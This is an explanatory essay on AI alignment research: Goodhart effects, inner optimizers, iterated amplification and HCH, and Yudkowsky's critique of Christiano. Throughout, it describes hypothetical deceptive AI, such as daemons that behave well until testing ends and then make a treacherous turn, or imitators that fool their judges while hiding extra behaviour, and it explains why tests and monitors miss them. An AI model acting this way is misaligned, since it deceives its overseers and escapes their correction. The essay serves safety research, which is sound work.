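This reassurance depends on extreme luck being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the result of over-optimizing depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructed a case in which large gaps are fairly common and go together with low true values, even though nobody in the model is trying to cheat. In one version, the true value averages 1 over all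 items but only about 1/10,000 over those that measure above 100.

The 2022 work on reward models found a similar reversal in language models. The researchers used one fixed model in place of human judges, trained a second model to imitate its scores, and optimized a language model against the second model. The true score, given by the fixed model, rose and then fell. The researchers attributed most of the fall to extremal effects, as when the second model learns that longer answers are better and the language model makes them far too long. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that others have found the same rise and fall in training without a separate reward model. The 2022 researchers didn't expect to see adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to plan any, and they warned that their trends might not hold once models could.

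### When somebody chooses the noise

Suppose a chain of shops tries out 1,000 applicants. Among 999 of them, skill and luck each have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 3 points. The other is a thief who would do 100 points of harm to the chain and has enough friends buying from him to reach any sales figure. The chain sets a minimum score and hires at random from those who beat it.

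| Minimum score | Honest applicants who pass, on average | Chance of hiring the thief | Average value of the hire | Average value if there were no thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 119 | 0.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 11% | −6 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 90% | −90 | 8.0 |

A stricter test gives a better hire unless the thief applies. In that case, it mostly removes honest people, because they rarely score high enough by luck, while the thief can score as high as necessary. The formula for expected skill doesn't work here because it assumes that nobody controls the noise.

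An adversary can exploit a test without cheating on it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent moves first and selects cases in which its own goal correlates with the noise in the other side's measure. For example, a recruitment agency might send applicants to a shop that hires by a week's sales, and secretly pay half of all applicants to steal customers for a rival. Charm raises a week's sales without making anyone a better employee, and half of the applicants have it, paid or not. The agency sends the shop only charming applicants whom it pays and charmless ones whom it doesn't. Half of those it sends are still paid by the agency, so a random hire is no riskier than before. But hiring by sales favours charm, so the shop ends up with the applicants the agency pays.

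### An opponent inside the search

The thief and the agency came from outside, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy will find such adversaries in her own search if the space of programs is large and rich enough. The programs are the applicants, and Emmy's test is the sales figure. A program that understands the test and aims to survive it can choose its answers as the thief chose a score. The malign prior has the same structure, with hypotheses as the applicants.

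In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Garrabrant explains why the rarity of such programs is little comfort. A single draw from a bell curve has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the average, but the largest of a million draws is practically certain to be that high.

Strong optimization also magnifies tiny errors in the target. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With a million numbers, it is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is 0.002 further from 0.499 than 0 is, and at least one number will almost certainly fall within 0.002 of 1. If the target is 0.501 instead, the winner is almost certainly near 0. Garrabrant concluded that people who rely on strong optimization need a mathematician's precision even to get a roughly right result. The conclusion depends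 on how strong the optimization is, and training a network isn't the same as picking the best of a million random draws.

Emmy would have less to worry about if she designed every part herself. Demski and Garrabrant think that aligning those parts, or subagents that an AI starts deliberately, might not be very hard. But at some point she won't know how to divide a problem any further and will have to use trial and error. Machine learning researchers already find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system themselves. If the search returns an inner optimizer, the goal can go wrong in two ways.

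Demski and Garrabrant expect the inner optimizer's goals to resemble good rules of thumb, because repeating the outer search would be pointless. If the outer search selects for making pizza, the inner optimizer's goals may be to knead dough and chop ingredients, much as natural selection produced people who enjoy sugar.

### What testing can miss

Wider testing would probably expose a subsystem that likes kneading dough, which Christiano called an upstream daemon. A downstream daemon can behave well until the tests end and then misbehave, and Bostrom called that kind of switch a "treacherous turn".

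Machine learning usually aims for good average performance, which has the same weakness as the error bound for Solomonoff induction. A system can perform well on average and still make its one bad error where it does the most damage.

One response is to stage the end of testing many times, so that the system can't tell the real launch from a rehearsal. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly, because users need to rule out even a single well-placed error, and learning methods are much better at reducing average error. Telling the system which moments matter wouldn't help either, because the method relies on the system not knowing, so that its behavior on unimportant questions will carry over to important ones.

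MIRI also published a mathematical argument for distrusting testing. Suppose you want a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can't read the code.

1. Take all programs that are L bits long. Some print 1s for a while and then a 0.
2. Write BB(L) for the longest that any program of this length waits before its first 0, among those that print one at all.
3. To be completely sure of a program chosen at random, you would have to watch it print BB(L) 1s.
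4. BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no formula could tell you in general how long to watch.

A close relative of BB, the largest number of steps that a Turing machine of a given size can take before stopping, shows how fast this growth is. For machines with two symbols, the limit is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. With six, it is far too large to write out.

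Even if every other program reveals itself early, the average wait is BB(L) divided by the number of programs, which still grows faster than any computable function. One program accounts for nearly all of that average, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The argument shows that testing alone can't provide certainty, but a long, clean record is still evidence. That evidence is much weaker if the search favors programs that wait on purpose, as a treacherous planner would.

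### Remedies and their limits

Demski and Garrabrant consider keeping the parts free of goals, so that Emmy could search over ways to make stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs. They object that a powerful inner optimizer has much the same reasons to become an agent that Gwern gave for tools. Limiting programs to short ones makes hidden exceptions less likely, but the difficulty of trusting a program grows extremely fast with its length. Limiting computation is appealing because treachery requires thought, but a slightly longer program can wait far longer before its first 0.

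Another option is to optimize less hard. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts with a distribution of options that people trust on average, discards all but the top fraction by score, and chooses at random from what is left. If the average overestimate in the trusted distribution is at most c, and the quantilizer keeps the top fraction f, the expected overestimate of its choice is at most c/f. Suppose the thief scores 20 but is worth −100. The overestimate is 120, or 0.12 when averaged over the 1,000 applicants. A chain that always hired the top scorer would hire the thief. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent has only a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, so its expected overestimate is at most 12, ignoring ordinary luck.

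The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know where one would come from. If a tenth of the applicants were thieves, they could fill the whole top 1 per cent. Lowering f tends to improve results until they suddenly get much worse, so it is tempting to lower it too far. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build helpers that are quantilizers.

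In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) proposed three checks for any safety plan. It should still work if the AI becomes much more capable, it should fail gracefully if the AI is less capable than expected, and it shouldn't depend on the AI's parts being about equally strong. For example, one part may suggest plans while another looks for flaws in them. If the suggester improves faster than the checker, it may find plans that exploit whatever the checker tends to miss. Garrabrant offered the checks as a vocabulary and thought people should know when their plan fails one, but didn't claim that every plan must pass.

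One reviewer doubted that relative strength was much of a problem, since developers can often measure it. In some schemes the checker is the same model one training step earlier, and one step changes little. The reply was that suggesting and checking are different skills, so a single model could improve much faster at one than the other. The reviewer agreed that such cases were the interesting ones.

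*Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* (2022) argues that planning for a weaker AI matters, though its writer had previously seen little value in it. One reading of the idea is that a design should survive a catastrophic failure in one of its parts. This is close to subsystem alignment, but it doesn't require every part to be good.

Demski and Garrabrant also suggest avoiding massive search and solving problems "by figuring things out", but they leave open how someone could do that for a problem they don't yet know how to solve.

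### Parts that cooperate

Many ordinary engineered systems contain parts that pursue narrow targets and never attempt a takeover. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, nostalgebraist wrote that the machine learning models they built at work had Goodhart problems all the time, but it was usually easy to limit the harm. One model only chose which of a set of items to show a user, and nostalgebraist thought that even a superhuman AI in its place couldn't do much damage through that output.

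Suppose the model picks 5 items out of 50. It has about 2.1 million possible answers, and if all 50 items are harmless, so is every answer. A company can therefore use the model without knowing what it optimizes for. This solution works well where it applies, which is probably in many parts of a large system. It doesn't apply to a part that writes programs or business plans, because nobody can approve all the possible answers in advance.

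Shah had a different objection, that a part with a subgoal needn't pursue it without limit. When writing a blog post, Shah aims to write a good one without thinking much about larger goals, but doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. The subgoal may come with a time limit, or Shah may use only familiar methods and consult the larger goals before trying a strange one. If people's subgoals work this way, an AI's might too. The objection is strong for subgoals that somebody sets, but a search that scores only results doesn't reward a part for holding back unless going further makes the results worse.

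Manheim replied to nostalgebraist that the basic difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the subsystem is. If you can't tell a subsystem the whole goal, it works from an incomplete one, and engineers don't fix a wrong model or a causal mistake until they find the right model. That is true, but it doesn't show that the result is dangerous, since an incomplete goal in a weak subsystem usually produces an ordinary bug.

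The best reply to the record of cooperation is that Demski and Garrabrant expect adversarial Goodhart effects to appear only under strong optimization, partly because a weak search won't find an adversary and partly because an adversary has no reason to act while people are still testing. If they are right, we should expect decades of well-behaved software whether or not powerful searches will produce hostile parts. The same reasoning makes their claim hard to check early, because a clean record is little evidence either way until searches are strong enough to produce an adversary.

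## Could malign parts arise inside HCH and iterated amplification?

Demski and Garrabrant worried about parts that nobody chose. Christiano's plan for building safe AI starts instead from deliberately chosen parts, all copies of the same careful person. Malign parts could still arise from what the copies tell each other or from the training that replaces the copies with a machine.

### A tree of copies

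Christiano described the ideal in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose a city asks Hugh which of two tram networks to build. He asks one copy of himself to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the networks would be, and a third to look for risks. The copy working on costs asks one new copy about construction and another about maintenance, and the other two also split their questions between two new copies each. The last six copies answer without help, and their answers go back through the first three copies to Hugh. Hugh and nine copies have worked on the problem, and none of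 them had to understand all of it.

This works only if the questions get smaller on the way down. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work. Questions that lead back to themselves are worse, because several different sets of answers may then fit the definition of HCH. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy would then repeat it, which is consistent with the definition even though no copy meant any harm. Christiano agreed that such solutions can exist when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

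The same commenter asked what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thinking each. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 copies of Hugh, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

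### Combining and imitating

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person. Iterated amplification is meant to approximate the tree by repeating a short loop:

1. A person receives a question, splits it into smaller ones, puts those to several copies of an AI system, and combines the answers.
2. Training adjusts the AI system to give, by itself and in one go, the answer that the whole team gave.
3. The improved system replaces the old copies, and the loop starts again.

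At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The system learns to copy those answers. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns to copy those answers too. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, but nobody has to run more than one level at a time.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five toy tasks. In one, the system sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item will be after, say, 40 shuffles. To split the question, one asks where the item will be after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position will be after 20 more. Another task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

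Amplification learned all five tasks, though it needed modestly more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. The researchers wanted this result because they designed the method for problems where nobody can supply the correct answers.

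They acknowledged the experiments' limits. A short program replaced the human and always split the questions sensibly, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. A computer could check every answer. The practice questions already covered all the smaller questions that came up along the way, which a designer would normally have to arrange. Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary when they announced it for OpenAI.

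The experiments also couldn't have revealed a malign part, since shuffling 64 items gives a system no reason to mislead anyone. Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage over human teams that the copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. That is true if training on a task gives a system no aims beyond the task, but people who worry about daemons dispute this assumption.

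The trained system also doesn't keep HCH's tree, and it may reach its answers in a completely different way from the people who split the questions. An argument that HCH is safe therefore doesn't show whether the system trained to imitate it is safe.

### Outvoting a bad copy

Christiano once supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. At that rate, about 1,100 of the copies in the ten-level tree would feel it.

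Combining people makes failure more likely. If a team of ten fails whenever one member does, and each member fails 1 per cent of the time, the team fails almost 10 per cent of the time. In October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification. Three copies of an agent talk for a while, each proposes an answer, and each votes for the proposals it approves of. The group adopts a proposal with the most votes.

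In the simplest version, the group goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies do. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Three such groups can then vote in the same way, which brings the failure rate down to about 0.23 per cent with nine copies. A third round takes 27 copies and gets it to about 0.0016 per cent.

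Voting does not help if the copies share a flaw. If the 10 per cent failure rate comes from one question in ten that fools every copy, it stays at 10 per cent however many copies vote. On a question that fools each copy independently 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three raises the failure rate to about 65 per cent. A commenter on Christiano's post noticed this problem.

Voting among language models has worked where the errors were independent. An online note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, reports that the MAKER paper used voting to complete a million steps without an error. But each step had a definite right answer that a program could check, and the note argues that independent errors are the hardest requirement to meet when language models do the checking.

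Open-ended questions are harder still. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't recognize each other's good answers, voting can't push the failure rate below 1 per cent. On a task that takes many steps, three good copies may have three different plans, and once the group takes the first step of one plan, the other two copies may not know how to continue it. Christiano also assumed that the copies are about equally able. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could steer the group towards failures too subtle for them to notice.

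Voting also uses up time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so the plan has to alternate between making the team more able and making it more reliable. Whether it gains overall depends on where it starts. Take teams of ten that fail if any member fails, followed by a vote among three teams:

| Failure rate of one copy | After combining ten | After a vote among three teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
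| 0.1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 65% | 72% |

Under these assumptions, the copies must start with a failure rate below about 1 in 300, or every round makes things worse. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that a real scheme could improve both ability and reliability.

### Messages that nobody should read

An attacker can exploit a flaw that every copy shares. Christiano imagined a person who goes badly wrong whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". Showing the phrase to ten copies of that person would make all ten fail. Later that month, he proposed security amplification, a method meant to make such inputs harder to find without first knowing what they are.

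His method was to stop any copy from reading a whole message. One copy is told only that there is a sentence made up of certain words. Each word is given to another copy, who can answer questions about it. The copies work out what the sentence means by asking each other questions. They also choose their own wording partly at random, so that the attacker can't easily get them to write the phrase to each other. The attacker now has to create a situation in which the copies come up with the phrase themselves, despite their precautions, rather than just send it to them.

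Arguments are harder to handle this way, because somebody eventually has to judge whether they are good, and some may be far more convincing than they deserve. Christiano hoped that a copy could review the steps by which it came to agree and ask whether they should have persuaded it. A sufficiently clever bad argument might pass that review, a review of the review, and so on forever. He had trouble constructing a plausible example, and wondered in what sense an argument that passed every review would be unreasonable. He later noted that this method of splitting up messages can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

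In another post he tried to put numbers on the idea. Imagine someone who picks questions at random using every method they can think of, and who half the time picks a part of some other random question. Let μ(Q) be the chance that they come up with question Q. The complexity of Q in bits is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

The argument goes as follows:

1. The group keeps splitting questions until they are too simple to split any further.
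2. Suppose every question that simple is harmless, so that the simplest attack on one person is more complex than that.
3. The group will then break up any question as complex as an attack before a member has to deal with it.
4. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on a person, and a group made of such groups should be harder to attack again.

Each part has to be simpler than the question it came from, and often will be. For example, "When did this happen?" might be part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or of asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Because many questions lead to this part, it turns up often. If each question has 16 parts, the random picker has a 1 in 32 chance of going from a given question to any given part, so the part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about that question.

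People could test whether simple questions are harmless. Christiano calculated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and that they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they aimed for likely ones. He was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions, or about 27 bits, would contain no attack on a careful person who knew about these problems. He was not comfortable assuming this for 10³⁰ questions, or about 100 bits, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start. He also said his definition of complexity couldn't be the right one.

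### What splitting loses

Splitting everything up also destroys some skills. Wei Dai gave the example of a translator, who has learned from many past translations and can use that knowledge only by reading the sentence. If no copy may read the sentence, the group can't use that knowledge. Christiano accepted the loss, and admitted that after enough rounds the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped the group could still learn whatever it needed from outside sources, including human experts. In one discussion, though, he conceded that the translation case might well make his most ambitious goal impossible.

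### Good people running a bad search

A group can also go wrong when every member behaves well. Christiano described two ways this could happen.

As the copies pass ideas around, they keep some and drop others, so the group acts as an outer process that selects among ideas. The ideas that survive will be good at surviving, but not necessarily true or useful. The memes Dai described in 2003 spread through societies in much the same way. Christiano thought such patterns might become powerful consequentialists and hoped voting and splitting would control them, but said the tools for analyzing the problem were missing.

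The other way takes only two reasonable questions. One copy asks what the user wants and gets back a description. Another asks which action is best according to that description. The group has now searched hard for whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure, and runs into the trouble Goodhart's law predicts. Christiano didn't think being sensible was enough to prevent this. He thought the person at the center of the scheme would have to understand which kinds of search are dangerous and avoid starting them, and that researchers needed to make progress on the theory first.

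The group might even run into an ordinary daemon, for example if it solves a problem by trying out many theories and one of them predicts well although no one can see why. In a 2018 discussion, Christiano argued that a daemon has to think about how to subvert the system. If the copies can follow its thoughts, they can check a theory for such thinking before relying on it. This relies heavily on the assumption that people can divide up the work of understanding a hostile mind as easily as the work of understanding a tram network.

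### An imitator with reasons of its own

A malign part could also arise outside the tree, in the imitation step. There, a training process searches for a network that reproduces the team's answers, and it could find a downstream daemon, which would answer as Hugh would only while doing so served its goals.

In February 2018 Christiano considered how to stop a trained system from ever failing catastrophically. He called this difficulty one of the most likely reasons his whole approach, which relies on existing machine learning methods, might turn out to be impossible. He distinguished benign failures, in which the system is out of its depth and makes mistakes, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all benign failures. This fits his usual definition of an aligned AI, which he gave on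 the podcast AXRP in 2021, as one that is trying to do what you want it to do.

He discussed three techniques and thought all of them would be much more likely to work if the overseer were smarter than the system in training. Amplification is supposed to ensure this, because the overseer is a person with many copies of the current system, while the system in training is a single new one.

**Adversarial training** uses an opponent to search for inputs that make the system do something terrible, then trains the system on those inputs. Christiano worried that some failures will always be too rare for the opponent to find. In his illustration, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year is about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year of testing would find about 25 failures. A million copies of the system deployed for a year would run for a million times as long and encounter about 20 more. He suggested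 helping the opponent, for example by letting it alter the system's internals as well as its inputs, within limits.

**Verification** means proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and they require a precise definition of catastrophe. One possibility was to prove that the fast system never departs, in ways that matter, from a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer. A commenter objected that such proofs would take far more checks than training does, and that each check would have to consult the slow model. Christiano replied that the extra work might be small if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the system's main task was hard.

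**Transparency** means looking inside the network. Christiano illustrated this with imaginary aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Tests might show that the humans always do as they're told, but if the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

He was more hopeful about finding hidden planners than about finding ordinary mistakes. He argued that gradient descent makes a part of a network intelligent only by adjusting it to do something useful in training. A planner clever enough to be dangerous must therefore have been running during training, when people could look for it, even if its behavior did not reveal it. He warned that this argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

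If developers use transparency to find bad motives and train each one away, they may end up with a system whose bad motives they can't see. Christiano advised developers to treat a visible catastrophic flaw as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

Dai asked how a human overseer could keep up as AI systems got faster, and what would happen when the overseer faced situations outside their own experience. Christiano answered that the human trains the AI for the next stage, and after some point the AI trains itself. If it is aligned in the situations it meets now, it has a hope of staying aligned in the ones it meets next. But this argument depends on the AI being aligned at every stage, so a daemon that appeared at one stage could corrupt all later ones.

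### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, gave the fullest criticism and included Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's first objection was that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. If you train kind people to carry out the steps of a computer program by hand, and none of them knows what the program does, their kindness doesn't affect what it does. Christiano had described people who live for a day and pass questions to one another without anyone seeing the whole picture, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules.

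As a test, Yudkowsky asked how people who can learn algebra in a day, and then stop existing, could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method for training neural networks is hard to explain to anyone without calculus. He could imagine them inventing it only if they were running an AI they didn't understand, and then their good intentions wouldn't carry over to that AI.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that contain none, combine them without adding any, and repeat. A reader objected that such pressure exists even between human bosses and employees. Christiano said he was trying to remove the pressure and didn't claim to have succeeded. He listed three sources he was still struggling with: the searches that people run to stay competitive,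 the selection of ideas that spread through the group, and harmful scheming that sometimes arises in the human being copied.

Commenters also argued about how much time each copy needs. One thought that 100,000 scientists with a week each could probably match one scientist with a year, but that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they became "human transistors". A person can absorb what others have found and add to it in a week, but nobody can hold the idea in ten minutes, so the thinking happens somewhere in the organization where no one is watching it. Christiano thought a group could divide up a theory as well as the work, with one copy looking after one condition the theory has to meet and a second copy looking after another.

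Yudkowsky's other main objection was about the imitation. He wanted a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but very hard to test that it isn't also, say, using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem by doing only what the person would do, which is why Christiano's idea excited him.

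But imitating someone exactly is harder than doing their job well. Copying a great Go player's style so closely that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating that player. A system able to imitate people that well would already be very powerful, and someone would have to trust it before the scheme could begin. Weaker imitation would again allow hidden extra behavior, since a system that only fools human judges could still do anything they can't detect.

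Yudkowsky also estimated how much checking would be needed for an idea he remembered from earlier conversations. Developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one was honest, and drop those that did badly when checked against a real person's work. A dishonest predictor could hide by putting only a millionth of its probability on false messages. Each check would then multiply its weight relative to an honest predictor by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million checks it would keep about 37 per cent of that weight, and after seven million about a thousandth. To allow for predictors that got lucky, he put the total at 14 million checks. Each check takes a day of someone's thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. Christiano thought that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor might be enough, but he had already become pessimistic about using crowds of predictors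 and now put more hope in verification and transparency. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one was almost certainly fatal.

Yudkowsky concluded that the plan couldn't produce a safe and powerful AI unless you already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, and said most of them, including daemons, would also affect MIRI's approach.

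Christiano had also said he would be optimistic that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations of people splitting up tasks as hard as Yudkowsky's. When someone asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said he didn't think so. There had been reasonable progress on easier questions, he said, but it was much slower than he had hoped.

No published result seems to have settled the dispute since then, but Christiano's position has moved. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed, describes the goal as building AI assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and only try to help the people who run them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano warned that ordinary machine learning can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, much like those he had feared inside the tree. By *My research methodology* (2021),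 he was looking for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI deceiving its makers, whatever networks turn out to be like. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rated imitative amplification a medium risk and training on a learned model of human preferences a high one. Its admittedly subjective assessment was that an amplified system would be very able to exploit its helpers but would have little incentive to. Yudkowsky would probably agree about the ability. The claim about incentive holds for a system that only wants to imitate, but nobody has yet shown how to check that this is all a powerful system wants.
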